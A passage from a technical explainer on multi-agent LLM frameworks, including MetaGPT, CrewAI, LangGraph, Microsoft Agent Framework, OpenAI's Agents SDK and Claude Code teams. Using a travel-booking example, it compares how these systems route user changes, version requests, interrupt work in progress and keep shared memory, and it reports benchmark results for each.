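ChatDev, another simulated software company from 2023, relies on conversation instead of the documents MetaGPT uses. It divides the work into a chain of subtasks and assigns each one to a pair of agents, such as a programmer and a reviewer, who talk until they reach a result. ChatDev then passes that result to the next pair. CAMEL, also from 2023, has a simpler arrangement in which one agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out.

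Routing within a pair is trivial because each agent receives everything the other writes, but information gets lost between pairs. If the travel team worked this way, the Planner and Flights might discuss a late landing at length and then record only the flight number and price. Hotels' conversation with the Planner would start from that record, although the Planner might still remember the late landing if the program kept its history. Hong and colleagues also mention that agents in dialogue can repeat an instruction instead of following it, or exchange messages without end.

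CrewAI also uses roles, but it passes information mainly through tasks. A developer gives each agent a role, a goal and tools, and agents can delegate work to one another during the run. A specialist then relies on what the delegating agent includes in the task. This suits self-contained jobs, such as finding a flight, better than jobs that depend on another agent's unfinished work.

### MetaGPT's results

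In 2023, MetaGPT set records on two sets of short programming problems. At the first attempt, it solved 85.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 in MBPP. These scores depend on GPT-4, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons behind them still help show which parts of the design mattered.

Hong and colleagues used a published score of 67% as GPT-4's baseline on HumanEval. When they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged 72.4%, or 81.2% when a small program extracted the code from its replies. They report that letting the Engineer run its code added 4.2 percentage points to MetaGPT's score. Without that gain, MetaGPT would have scored 81.7%, about one problem more than a single GPT-4 call with the extraction program. The roles, documents and subscriptions together seem to have added almost nothing on this test. This isn't very surprising, because each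 problem requires one function and comes with a full description, so a team has little to share.

For larger projects, Hong and colleagues built a set of 70 tasks called SoftwareDev, with requests such as a snake game or a program for processing spreadsheets. They compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven of them:

| Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the program ran, from 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
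| Corrections by a person | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per line of code | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |

Most of the improvement in how well programs ran was present even when the Engineer didn't run any code, which is decent evidence that something about MetaGPT's organisation helped. Over all 70 tasks, the version that didn't run code averaged 3.36. Hong and colleagues treat low token use per line as a sign of productivity, but long programs do better on this measure, and MetaGPT used more tokens overall.

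The comparison can't show what helped, because the two systems have different prompts, roles, documents and routes. In a separate test on two tasks, Hong and colleagues added roles to one system. An Engineer working alone scored 1.0 and needed 10 corrections. With a Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager added, the score rose to 4.0 and corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. But each new role also brought a new document and new instructions, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the roles from that of the documents either.

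None of these experiments isolates the effect of subscriptions, because none compares subscriptions with broadcast while keeping the roles, documents and code execution the same. Subscriptions may therefore have improved MetaGPT's programs, made no difference, or even harmed them by keeping the PRD from an agent that needed it.

Subscriptions presumably saved some tokens, but the saving isn't essential for projects of this size. A whole SoftwareDev project used about 31,000 tokens across all its calls, and even a small open model can now take 130,000 in one context. The case for subscriptions here depends more on whether irrelevant documents distract the agents.

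### Framework comparisons from 2026

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared nine frameworks, keeping the model the same in most tests. They did not include MetaGPT, and they point out that its developers had evaluated only one fixed design.

One of their examples is almost the same as the travel team. A Planner, Flight, Hotel and Budget agent arrange a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500, using a search tool and a calculator. In LangGraph, the developer draws the routes in advance as a graph, and each agent passes on what the next one needs. In CrewAI, the Planner delegates to the others during the run. A third version, which Orogat and colleagues wrote themselves, keeps the state of the trip in a shared environment that every agent observes. All three used the model GPT-4o-mini:

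| Version | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Can a developer retrieve every prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 4 | 138 | 45 | Yes |
| CrewAI | 7 | 2,677 | 463 | No |
| Shared environment | 4 | 296 | 204 | Yes |

CrewAI used about 19 times as many input tokens as LangGraph. Routing accounts for only part of the difference, because the versions also used tools differently. LangGraph ran the tools as fixed steps in the graph, while each CrewAI specialist needed an extra model call to read the tool's result. The shared-environment version made the same number of model calls as LangGraph but used about twice as many input tokens, because every agent read the state of the whole trip instead of only its own part.

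The last column may matter more than the token counts. CrewAI doesn't expose the prompts it writes for delegation, which is a serious drawback when debugging inconsistent context. If the Hotels agent booked the wrong night, a developer couldn't check directly whether the delegated task had included the arrival day.

A framework's type is a poor guide to its speed. Orogat and colleagues asked each framework to add 2 and 2. A direct call to the model typically took 495 milliseconds, LangGraph took 548 and CrewAI 741. Concordia, a framework for simulations in which a "game master" model interprets every action, took over 30 seconds. A minimal shared-environment framework that the researchers built themselves took 522 milliseconds, so most of Concordia's delay came from its implementation rather than its type.

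#### Job titles, procedures and formats

Orogat and colleagues also tested whether job titles help. They had GPT-4o-mini write programs that make predictions from five datasets, and told it that it was a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer, or gave it no title. The titles made almost no difference, but written instructions from experts made a large difference on some datasets. With these instructions, the score for predicting Yelp star ratings rose from about 42 to at least 96 out of 100, even without a title. Some versions scored a perfect 100, which is suspiciously high for star ratings, so it is safer to trust that the instructions helped than to trust how much they helped.

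This fits MetaGPT's emphasis on operating procedures, and suggests that calling an agent "Architect" contributes little by itself. Role titles can still be useful for routing, since subscriptions and delegated tasks can refer to them.

Strict formats made weaker models less accurate. CrewAI has an optional planning step in which the model must write its plan in a set structure. On grade-school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen-7B broke the required format 84.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 13.0% to 3.4%. With a free-form plan, its accuracy rose to 28.7%. The most capable models in the study, including Claude Opus 5, never broke the format, but planning slowed them down and barely changed their accuracy.

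Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy in weaker models to formatting failures. This doesn't explain the drop for GPT-4.1, which never broke the format. Its accuracy on harder mathematics problems still fell from 86% to 60% with CrewAI's planning step, but only to 84% with a free-form plan. A structured document can evidently make the work worse even when an agent fills it in correctly, so copying MetaGPT's forms may carry the same risk.

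#### Routes and revisions

Orogat and colleagues compared routes by giving teams of 4 to 100 agents coordination puzzles from *AgentsNet*. They generated the networks themselves, so the results describe network shapes and not any vendor's product. Sparse networks did well when an agent only had to avoid clashing with its neighbours. When all the agents had to agree on one value, only the network in which every agent received messages from every other succeeded consistently, and it took three rounds at every team size.

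Full connection also used fewer tokens on the agreement task. With 100 agents, it used about 2.6 million, while the sparse graphs that failed ran for many more rounds and used between 5.7 and 18.3 million. A team can combine the two approaches by having every agent subscribe to the few facts they must all share, such as the travel dates, and keeping narrower subscriptions for everything else.

But sending everyone a new date doesn't remove the old one. Orogat and colleagues tested several frameworks' built-in memory on questions about facts that had changed, using the model gpt-oss-20b. LangGraph's retrieval-only version did best, scoring 36.0 out of 100 on questions that depended on one changed fact and 4.5 on those that required combining several. CrewAI scored 26.2 and 0.8. All the built-in memories they tested could only add entries, not revise or remove them.

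## How do the user's request and later changes reach every agent?

Most messages in a team help an agent do its job, but the user's request determines what that job is. If the Hotels agent never receives the user's new dates, it can still find a cheap, quiet room near the centre, but for the wrong nights. Checking its work against its instructions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the instructions still contain the old dates.

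Systems deliver the request in four main ways, and each needs something different to happen when the user changes it:

| Method | What Hotels starts with | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the request to every agent | The user's own words | The program copies the new message too |
| A lead restating it in each assignment | The lead's version of the request | The lead realises that the change affects Hotels and writes to it |
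| Passing the conversation at a handoff | What the user and earlier agents wrote | Another agent hands control to Hotels |
| Keeping it in a file that all agents load | The file as it stood when Hotels loaded it | Somebody edits the file and Hotels loads it again |

### Copies in Microsoft's group chat

In Microsoft Agent Framework's group chat, the user's request opens a conversation that every agent sees. Each agent has its own session, and the orchestrator keeps the sessions in sync by broadcasting each response.

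The agents do not share a single session object. Microsoft explains that different types of agent may implement sessions differently, so sharing one could make the agents process and maintain context inconsistently. For instance, one type might store the text of the conversation, while another might store only an ID for a conversation on the model provider's servers. The sessions are not kept separate for privacy, since every agent receives the whole conversation.

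This works well partly because only one agent speaks at a time, so the orchestrator has an obvious moment to update everyone, which it would not have if the agents worked in parallel.

Microsoft's examples supply the user's message at the start and then let the agents talk until they reach a limit, such as five turns. A developer who wants to accept changes during the conversation must decide where to put them. If the application adds the new dates to the conversation as a user message, Hotels will have them before its next turn. But if Flights has a tool for asking the user questions, the user might give the new dates in reply to Flights. The orchestrator broadcasts Flights' response, so if Flights reports only a fare of €240, Hotels will probably still use 12 May.

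### A lead that restates the request

An agent that a lead delegates work to usually starts without the lead's conversation. In Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems*, the delegated agent gets "a clean task description" in its own session. In Claude Code, the lead passes an ordinary subagent only a prompt, so Anthropic advises including in it any decisions the subagent needs. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. In the hosted service described in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the lead uses a setting called *fork_turns* to choose how much of its conversation to pass on.

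Restating the request helps because the Planner can turn "a few days in Lisbon around the middle of May" into dates that Hotels can search for. But if the Planner gets a date wrong, Hotels has nothing to compare it with. The MetaGPT agents that read only the product requirement document have a similar problem. Adding the user's exact words below the assignment would add a few dozen tokens and make some of these mistakes visible.

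A lead also makes it less likely that the user will tell the wrong agent about a change. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes a version in which all routing passes through the main agent and subagents normally don't talk to the user. The user would therefore tell the Planner about the new dates, but the Planner would still have to work out which of its earlier assignments are now wrong.

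It can be hard for a developer to check whether the lead told Hotels about 19 May. In OpenAI's hosted service, messages between agents are encrypted, so the log shows that the lead wrote to Hotels but not what it wrote.

Systems also differ in whether they tell the receiving agent who wrote the text it receives. In one of LangChain's examples, a handoff tool replaces the conversation with a task description that the previous agent wrote, and labels it as a message from the user. If the Planner got a date wrong in that description, the wrong date would appear to come from the user.

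Claude Code does the opposite and tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session. A teammate can't give consent on the user's behalf, so Flights can tell Hotels about the new dates but can't pass on the user's permission to pay a cancellation fee. This seems safer, because the receiving agent can still act on the information while knowing that it's second-hand.

### Claude Code's agent teams

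In Claude Code's agent teams, each teammate starts with a prompt in which the lead restates the task and a shared file containing the project's instructions.

The user can also open any teammate's session and write to it directly. Anthropic presents this as a way to redirect a teammate or give it more instructions. But the user could easily tell Flights about 19 May and assume that the whole team has been told, when Hotels receives the change only if somebody passes it on.

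Flights could message Hotels, but it would have to message the lead separately. If it messages neither, the lead may still find out when Flights finishes, because the program automatically sends the lead each teammate's final answer. But that answer would have to mention the dates, and Hotels could have booked a room by then.

The task list helps if the lead sets it up carefully. A teammate can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. If booking a hotel depended on choosing a flight, no teammate could claim the booking while Flights was still searching for new dates. But completing the flight task would unblock the hotel task without updating its description, which could still ask for a room from 12 May.

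#### A file that every agent loads

Claude Code keeps project instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. People mostly use it for standing information, such as how to test a program, but it could also hold the dates of a trip. Claude Code reads the file at the start of each session, so a teammate that joined after somebody changed the dates in the file would have the right ones.

Teammates that are already running may not see an edit to the file. Plannotator, a third-party guide, explains that a session picks up the edit after the next */compact*, a command that shortens a long conversation, or when the user opens */memory*. Otherwise, the edit takes effect only in a new session. The Hotels agent could therefore keep searching for rooms on 12 May after the date in the file had changed to 19 May, while a teammate that joined after the edit would have the new date.

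The file is better at preventing agents from forgetting the request. Anthropic says that an instruction given only in the conversation can disappear when the program compacts the conversation, whereas the program rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk. Whoever changes the dates should replace the old ones rather than add new ones below, because Claude may follow either of two contradictory instructions.

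Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents never load the file, which saves time and money, so a lead that uses them needs to put the dates in the prompt. A developer can log which instruction files each session loads and when, to check whether Hotels has loaded the file since the edit.

A team could also use both methods, keeping the dates in the file and sending each affected agent a short message to read it again. The message could then be the same for everyone, and an agent that missed it would still find the right dates the next time it opened the file.

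### What crosses at a handoff

OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes how one agent hands a conversation to another in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Each possible handoff is a tool the model can call, with a name such as *transfer_to_refund_agent*. When the model calls it, the named agent takes over and by default receives the entire previous conversation. If Flights handed off to Hotels, Hotels would receive the user's message about 19 May even though the user had sent it to Flights.

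A developer can change this with an input filter, a function that edits the history before the next agent receives it. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. A filter that kept only the last ten messages could remove the €1,500 limit, which the user mentioned at the beginning.

The default has also changed between versions. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.6.0 began packing the earlier conversation into a single message from the assistant, and version 0.7.0 turned this off by default but left it as an option. An application that upgraded through both versions could have given its agents different inputs after each upgrade, with no change to its own routing code. In the packed form, the user's new dates reach Hotels inside a message labelled as the assistant's. It's unclear whether this makes a model more likely to overlook them.

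#### Microsoft's version

Microsoft's handoff system shares information between agents even without a handoff. Each agent has its own session, and there is no orchestrator. Whenever an agent responds, it broadcasts its response and any user input it has received to all the others. Restrictions on handoffs limit who can take over but don't affect who receives these messages.

After Flights answers the user, Hotels has the new dates in its session, but the program doesn't call Hotels' model until another agent hands it control. Suppose Flights replies that the user will now leave on 19 May, and the user is satisfied and closes the chat. Hotels' reservation is still for the old dates because, although routing delivered the new ones, the program never selected Hotels as the next speaker.

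Microsoft also leaves tool calls and their results out of the broadcast. If the user had entered the new dates in a form that Flights opened with a tool, the other agents would get the dates only if Flights repeated them. They would also learn about a late landing in Flights' search results only if Flights mentioned it.

According to Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), the Python version of the handoff pattern sends the user's next message to the last specialist that spoke, while the .NET version sends it to the starting agent unless the developer turns on a setting. The same travel team would therefore give the date change to Flights in Python and to the Planner in .NET. Going back to the specialist makes sense for "is there an earlier flight?", but the Planner is more likely to account for the effect of new dates on the hotel.

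#### LangGraph's version

When LangGraph agents are separate parts of a graph, the developer has to decide which messages pass between them. LangChain's *Handoffs* recommends passing only the message in which the agent called the handoff tool and an artificial reply confirming the transfer. It argues that another agent's internal reasoning can confuse the recipient and uses extra tokens. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* instead recommends designing agents around the shared history, without manual summaries.

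LangChain's advice is less restrictive than it sounds, because its sample code calls each agent with the parent graph's state, which includes the user's messages. If the user sends the new dates to that graph and the application keeps the graph's state between turns, the Hotels agent will see the dates the next time it runs.

The risk comes when Flights pauses inside its own part of the graph to ask the user something. The user's answer is then in Flights' own conversation, and the two messages passed to Hotels may show only that Flights transferred control. LangChain suggests adding a summary to the confirmation if the next agent needs more context, so a developer could require every confirmation to include the current dates.

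### Does Hotels learn about the change?

Suppose Hotels is searching for a room from 12 to 16 May. The user tells Flights to change the trip to 19–23 May, and Flights starts a new search without writing to Hotels:

| Design | Does Hotels learn of it? | When? | Through whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel team's original listener lists | Only if Budget and the Planner both repeat the dates | Next round, after Hotels has acted once on the old dates | Budget, then the Planner |
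| Microsoft group chat | Yes, if the user's message joins the conversation or Flights' response includes the dates | Before its next turn | The orchestrator |
| Microsoft handoff | Yes, unless the dates came through a tool and Flights doesn't repeat them | Its session has them when Flights responds, and its model reads them when it gets control | Flights' broadcast |
| OpenAI Agents SDK handoff | Only if an agent hands off to Hotels | At the handoff | The program, which passes on the conversation |
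| LangGraph, passing two messages | Yes, if the parent graph has the user's message and Hotels runs again | On its next run | The parent graph's state |
| Claude Code team | Not automatically | When someone writes to it, or when it reloads an edited file | A teammate, the lead, the user or the file |

With a lead and ordinary subagents, the user would normally tell the Planner about the change, not Flights, so Hotels would learn of it from the Planner's message.

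Several of these designs depend on an agent realising that another agent needs the dates. Having the surrounding program copy the user's messages to every agent would be more reliable, because every message passes through that program, whichever agent the user addresses. For a team of four, the extra tokens are trivial.

Agents can misread the user's wording, though. "The second one, but a week later" makes sense to Flights, which has just listed three flights, but not to Hotels. And if Hotels received "a week later" from the program and then again from the Planner, it might apply the change twice and move the trip to 26 May. The program should therefore send the resulting dates, which do no harm if they arrive twice. Working them out may take a model call, and the user can confirm them if there's any doubt.

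### Acknowledgements

A sender who gets an acknowledgement knows that the message arrived, but also needs to know where. In Claude Code, for example, "sent" means only that the message is in the mailbox file.

OpenAI's hosted service gives a stronger confirmation for tool results. An application can insert a result while the agents are still running, and the service reports whether it added the result. If the run had already finished, the service returns the result, and the application has to send it in a new request. An application that ignored this failure notice would continue as though the agent had the result.

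An agent may have a change in its context and still not act on it. The most useful acknowledgement for the travel team would therefore give the dates and the state of the work, for example "19–23 May. I have stopped searching for 12–16 May and have not booked anything." Ordinary code can compare those dates with the request. A reply of "Understood" is much less useful, because a model can easily write it and continue with its old plan.

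This takes about one short model call for each affected agent. The program also needs a rule for when an agent has not replied, such as allowing no bookings until Hotels replies.

### Version numbers on the request

A version number shows which version of the request an agent used. Suppose the program labels the original request version 1, and Hotels quotes €520 for a room from 12 to 16 May. The user then changes the dates, which creates version 2, and Flights quotes €240 for the new trip. Budget adds the two prices and gets €760, which is well under the limit, but the total is wrong for the new trip because the hotel price is for the version 1 dates.

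If each quote carries its version number, Budget can see that Hotels used version 1 and ask for a new quote. This works even if Hotels never received the change, because Budget can detect the problem itself.

A single number for the whole request causes unnecessary work. If the user lowers the limit to €1,300, the room price is still correct. The program can give each part of the request its own number instead. Let $V_f$ be the current version of part $f$, and $v_f$ the version an agent used. A result is up to date if

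$$v_f = V_f \text{ for every part } f \text{ that the agent used.}$$

When the limit changes, the Budget agent has to check the total again. The new limit doesn't affect the Hotels agent's quote, which depends on the city and dates.

The program should assign these version numbers, not the agents. If the user gave the new dates only to Flights and Flights did not update the number, the request would still be at version 1 and Hotels' old quote would pass the check.

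Claude Code similarly records when an agent last wrote each of its own notes, in a field called *modified*, so that the user and the agent can judge how current a note is. But a recently written note can still contain old information. If the user changed the dates at 10:00 and Hotels wrote down 12 May at 10:05, the note with the wrong date would look newer. Claude Code can also run a developer's check when a teammate tries to mark a task as complete, and keep the task open if the check fails. A developer could use this to reject work with an old version number.

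### Stopping work in progress

The Hotels agent may be halfway through a search when the dates change. In OpenAI's hosted service, the lead can use *send_message* to queue a message without starting a turn. If Hotels were idle, it would stay idle with the new dates in its queue. *followup_task* gives Hotels more work and starts or resumes its turn. *interrupt_agent* interrupts its current turn but keeps its context.

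For the date change, the Planner should interrupt Hotels and then give it a follow-up task. The old dates remain in Hotels' context, so the task should state that 19–23 May replaces 12–16 May.

In Claude Code, the user can interrupt a teammate's current turn or stop the teammate. A shutdown request is slower, because the teammate first finishes its current request or tool call, which could be the booking.

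LangChain offers four policies for a user who writes again before a run has finished. They belong to its hosting product and aren't in the open-source version of LangGraph:

- **Enqueue** finishes the current run before it processes the new message. This is the default, so the travel team might book the whole trip for 12 May before reading that the dates had changed.
- **Reject** refuses the new message, and the user has to send it again later.
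- **Interrupt** stops the run but keeps its progress. The developer has to deal with tool calls that had started but not finished.
- **Rollback** undoes the run, including the message that started it, and treats the new message as a fresh request.

Rollback can lose details that the user's change doesn't repeat. If only the first message mentioned Lisbon and the €1,500 limit, replacing it with "make it 19–23 May" would lose both. Rollback also can't cancel a room that Hotels has already booked with a real hotel. If a booking is interrupted, the hotel may have accepted it before the program received the confirmation, so Hotels should look up the reservation before trying again.

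A developer can reduce these risks by requiring approval for bookings. Microsoft's framework can pause until a person approves a tool call, and it can save the workflow if that takes hours or days. But the user might change the dates during the wait and then approve the old request without looking closely. The approval screen should therefore show the dates, and the booking tool should compare version numbers just before it contacts the hotel. If the program has recorded the change, this check will stop the wrong booking even if every message to Hotels was lost.

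## How can a team of agents keep a shared memory?

A shared trip file works as a simple team memory as long as each agent reloads it after an edit. A store that every agent can write to is harder to manage, because it can fill up with old, repeated and contradictory records.

### Hearsay-II's blackboard

Shared stores of this kind are much older than language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s to understand speech. It consisted of independent specialist programs that communicated through a common database, called the blackboard. One specialist proposed syllables from the sound, another proposed words from the syllables, and another tried to build phrases from the words. Hearsay-II correctly interpreted 90% of test sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

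The system repeated these steps:

1. A specialist writes a hypothesis on the blackboard, for instance that a stretch of sound is the word "tell".
2. A monitor detects the change and queues a check for each specialist that handles changes of this kind.
3. If the check finds that the specialist can contribute, it adds the specialist's action to the queue.
4. A scheduler estimates how useful each waiting job would be and runs the one with the highest priority.

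The specialists didn't have to keep rereading the blackboard, because the monitor started them when something relevant changed.

The blackboard was designed to hold contradictory hypotheses. It could keep both "till" and "tell" for the same moment in the recording, each with a credibility rating, until the system settled on an interpretation that used only one. This works well for a recording because the speaker said one thing, and further evidence helps to identify it. A credibility rating can't represent the travel team's problem, which is that 12 May was the right date and then stopped being right.

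### Blackboards for language models

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) keeps the blackboard, the specialists and the controller, but uses a language model as the controller. In each round, the controller reads the board and picks the agents that should act. Each chosen agent receives the whole board as its prompt and writes its output back to it. The agents have no memories of their own and, unlike MetaGPT's agents, communicate only through the board.

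Two of the agents maintain the board. A cleaner removes useless or repeated messages. A conflict-resolver looks for contradictions and names the agents responsible. Those agents then discuss the contradiction in a private part of the board and write new messages.

Over six sets of test questions, this system averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.6% for the best rival team and 80.1% for a single Qwen model told to reason step by step. On one set of mathematics problems, the single model scored higher, 76.4% against 72.8%. The team mixed Qwen with a weaker model, and a team of only Qwen agents scored 78.6%. The blackboard therefore added at most a point or two on these questions.

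The gains were larger where the agents held different information. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) divided a large collection of data files among helper agents, each of which studied its own files in advance. A main agent posted requests on a board without addressing them to a particular helper, and each helper decided whether it could answer. This system solved 13% to 57% more problems, in relative terms, than the best alternative. The alternatives included a team whose coordinator assigned the work and so had to know what each helper could do.

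The helpers post their answers to a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that the helpers don't influence one another. In the travel team, every agent could see Hotels' request for an arrival time, but Budget couldn't see Flights' answer.

Many LLM systems also lack Hearsay-II's monitor, so an agent has to think to check the store again. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), some agents needed a value that a partner would write. All of them listed the store's contents at their first step, when it was still empty, and the partner's first entry typically came one step later. An extra clause in the wording affected whether they looked again. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in at most 1 of 50 runs even with a shared store. When each GPT-6 Astra agent had a private store instead, joint success fell to zero, though the agents kept rereading their stores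 for a value that could never arrive.

A developer can replace the monitor with a few lines of ordinary code that notify Hotels whenever the dates in the trip file change.

### Four ways to arrange the store

| Design | How Hotels gets the new dates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private memories with selective exchange | Another agent sends them, and Hotels stores its own copy | The copies can drift apart |
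| One store open to all | It reads the trip file | It also finds every rejected flight and draft budget |
| One store with access rules | It reads the trip file, if the rules allow | A wrong rule hides a fact that Hotels needs |
| One store that merges equivalent records | It recalls them, if it also recorded them | A wrong merge can destroy a fact |

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current frameworks mostly use one of the first two. It recommends access rules based on roles, so that a project manager agent could read a summary of a developer agent's work but not the code itself. Some research systems already have such rules. *AIM* (2026) has a language model decide which memories should be private, so users don't have to label them by hand, but access then depends on the model's judgement.

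Opening the store to everyone creates a problem besides privacy. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) built *CoMemBench*, a set of 800 workflows in which some records are necessary for an agent's job and others look suitable but don't apply, such as a superseded version or a result from another branch of the work. They found that giving agents more context made the necessary information more available, but could also make agents worse at avoiding the records that didn't apply.

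When agents keep private memories, the main decision is what to share. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) compared two ways to fill a shared pool with lessons from different users' sessions. Condensing each user's experience first gave a smaller pool and better results than writing to the pool directly from the raw sessions. The local memories were rebuilt for each version, so differences between them may explain part of the gain.

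### A separate memory for each role

Yuen, Gomez Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Memory Agents*, argue that a common summary loses the details each specialist needs. They give every agent a memory with fixed headings suited to its role, such as "current position" or "proposed solution". After an agent speaks, a model rewrites that agent's memory:

$$M_{n,m} = f(M_{n,m-1}, O_{n,m}).$$

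Here $M_{n,m}$ is agent $n$'s memory after turn $m$, and $O_{n,m}$ is what the agent has just written. For the agent's next turn, the program builds a context from the original task, this memory, and as many recent messages as fit.

On a set of planning puzzles, this design had an average reward of 0.083, compared with 0.060 for the next best, a memory modelled on MetaGPT's, and 0.023 for a team with no memory. This design also used the most tokens. The results are weak evidence because Yuen and colleagues ran the test only once, with a small model that did badly under every design.

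Their other test is somewhat better. Eight agents designed a data-processing system for self-driving cars, ten times with the new memories and ten times with only the conversation. A language model graded the designs from 1 to 10. With the new memories, the average score rose from 5 to 7 for scalability and from 3.6 to 4.9 for reliability, while the improvement in usability could have been chance. Those runs also used about a third more tokens. The scores rose partly because the designs contained more detail, and nobody built the designs to see whether they worked.

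The update rule has a serious flaw for the travel team, because an agent's memory changes only in response to its own output. If Flights announces the new dates, they enter Hotels' memory only if Hotels happens to repeat them. Flights' message will eventually drop out of the recent conversation, while the original request, with 12 May in it, stays at the top of the context for the whole run. A developer who uses this design should replace the original request when the user changes it.

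### Merging what several agents recorded

When ten agents with private memories witness the same event, the system stores it ten times. *Agentsensus* (Pan, 2026) tested a store that merges such copies. The tests used simulated stories in which language models play the characters of two Chinese novels and *Hamlet*, or the institutions in the Russia–Ukraine war.

When an agent records something, the program does the following:

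1. It splits the text into statements that make sense by themselves.
2. It compares each statement with the whole store and picks up to five similar records, with a cosine similarity above 0.70.
3. A language model decides whether one of them describes the same event.
4. If so, the program keeps the shorter of the two texts and lists both agents as owners. Otherwise it adds a new record.

An agent can recall only records that it owns. If Flights and Budget both note the late landing, the store merges their notes into one record with two owners. Hotels still can't see that record, but a developer can tell at once from the list of owners that Hotels is missing.

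Pan compared this with a private stream for each character, with G-Memory, which stores past interactions together with general lessons drawn from them, and with Collaborative Memory, a single store with access rules. These are the numbers of records each design added during the simulation:

| Story | Merging store | Private streams | G-Memory | Collaborative Memory | Merging store's records with several owners |
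|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three Kingdoms* | 974 | 1,251 | 1,434 | 1,455 | 19% |
| *Dream of the Red Chamber* | 438 | 785 | 882 | 789 | 24% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 814 | 1,268 | 1,191 | 1,091 | 14% |
| *Hamlet* | 130 | 200 | 193 | 214 | 28% |

The merging store added 22% to 44% fewer records than its closest rival. Without merging, the *Three Kingdoms* store was 3.1 times as large after 40 rounds. Most of that difference comes from the history loaded at the start, which has many witnesses per event. The simulation added 813 records without merging and 539 with it, so a team that starts with an empty store should expect the smaller saving, about 34%.

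The stories were no better or worse with the merging store. Pan scored four aspects of quality in each of the four worlds, and the merging store came first in 4 of the 16 comparisons. The differences in score were about as large as the variation between repeated gradings. Each design ran only once per story.

Agents also had more to read, even though the store was smaller. When an agent recalled something, the program also returned every linked record that the agent owned, so a typical search returned 32 records, compared with 5 in the other designs. Writing to the store took about twice as long because of the extra model call.

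Keeping the shorter text turned out to be a mistake. Of the 147 merges Pan could examine in detail, 30% had lost a character's name and 12% had lost the person who gave the order. The travel team could likewise lose the fact that the user chose 19 May, and be left with a date that might be an agent's guess. Only five of the 147 merges (about 3%) combined different events, but a model might make the same mistake with "leave on 12 May" and "leave on 19 May".

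If the model correctly keeps those two sentences apart, the store contains both dates. Agents had tools for revising and deleting records but never used them, in any story or with any of the four designs. More prominent instructions might have helped, but Pan didn't try them. Without evidence that such instructions work, a developer should have the program retire old records rather than rely on the agents to do it.

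### The analogy with computer memory

Yu and colleagues suggest approaching these problems the way computer architects approach memory. A computer has input and output devices, a small, fast cache, and a larger, slower main memory. For the Hotels agent, the user's messages and search results are input, its context is the cache, and the trip file is main memory. A team with one store is like processors that share a memory, while a team with private stores is like separate machines that have to synchronize.

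Agent teams lack the kind of standard rules that computers have for moving data between caches and accessing memory. There are no accepted rules about whether one agent may read or change another's long-term memory, or whether the unit of access is a document, a passage or a single record.

The analogy with computer memory fails because outdated text has to be identified by its meaning. When one processor changes a value, the hardware can use the value's address to find the other copies and mark them as invalid. Text in an agent's memory has no such address. "Check in on 12 May" and "book four nights from the day we land" both depend on the flight, but if the flight's date changes, the first is wrong and the second is still right. Ordinary code can't tell which one is wrong, and a model that reads them may make a mistake.

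Yu and colleagues divide consistency into two problems. The first is when, and in what order, each agent's changes become visible to the others. The second is what a reader should do with conflicting versions. Hardware designers have precise models for the first problem. The second is harder for agents, because even if the Hotels agent sees 12 May and then 19 May, it still has to work out whether the user moved the trip or planned another one.

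### What a record should contain

Much of that guessing disappears if each record carries a few extra fields. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define a write to memory as a writer, some content, a scope, a time and a source history, and their records can also link to the ones they replace. For the travel team, a record might look like this:

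| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and property | Lisbon trip, dates | Finding other records of the same fact |
| Content | 19–23 May | The fact itself |
| Scope | All four agents | Deciding who may read it |
| Writer and source | Planner, from the user's second message | Telling a decision by the user from an agent's guess |
| Time | 10:00 | Putting changes in order |
| Replaces | Record 14, "12–16 May" | Marking the old record as outdated |

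The subject and property act like an address for the record. As with Claude Code's notes, agents can't tell from the time alone which record is current, but they can tell from the link to the replaced record.

The source also affects what an agent may do with a record. *MAP-Graph* (2026) distinguishes whether a record is relevant from whether a particular agent may use it for a particular action. Flights' guess that the user would accept €1,600 is relevant to Hotels' search but shouldn't be enough to justify a booking.

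*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, finds that tests of agent memory mostly measure recall. They seldom check whether a system can identify a record's source, resolve conflicts or retire outdated records.

### Testing Governed Shared Memory

Margalit and colleagues did test for these things. They list four ways in which shared memory can fail, and they measured each on MemClaw, a commercial memory service that groups a customer's agents into "fleets":

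| Failure | Example in the travel team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized leakage | Hotels reads a passport number meant only for Flights | 72 of 164 searches returned a record that the agent shouldn't have seen |
| Stale propagation | Hotels goes on finding the old dates | 117 of 120 searches by teammates found a new fact within 30 seconds |
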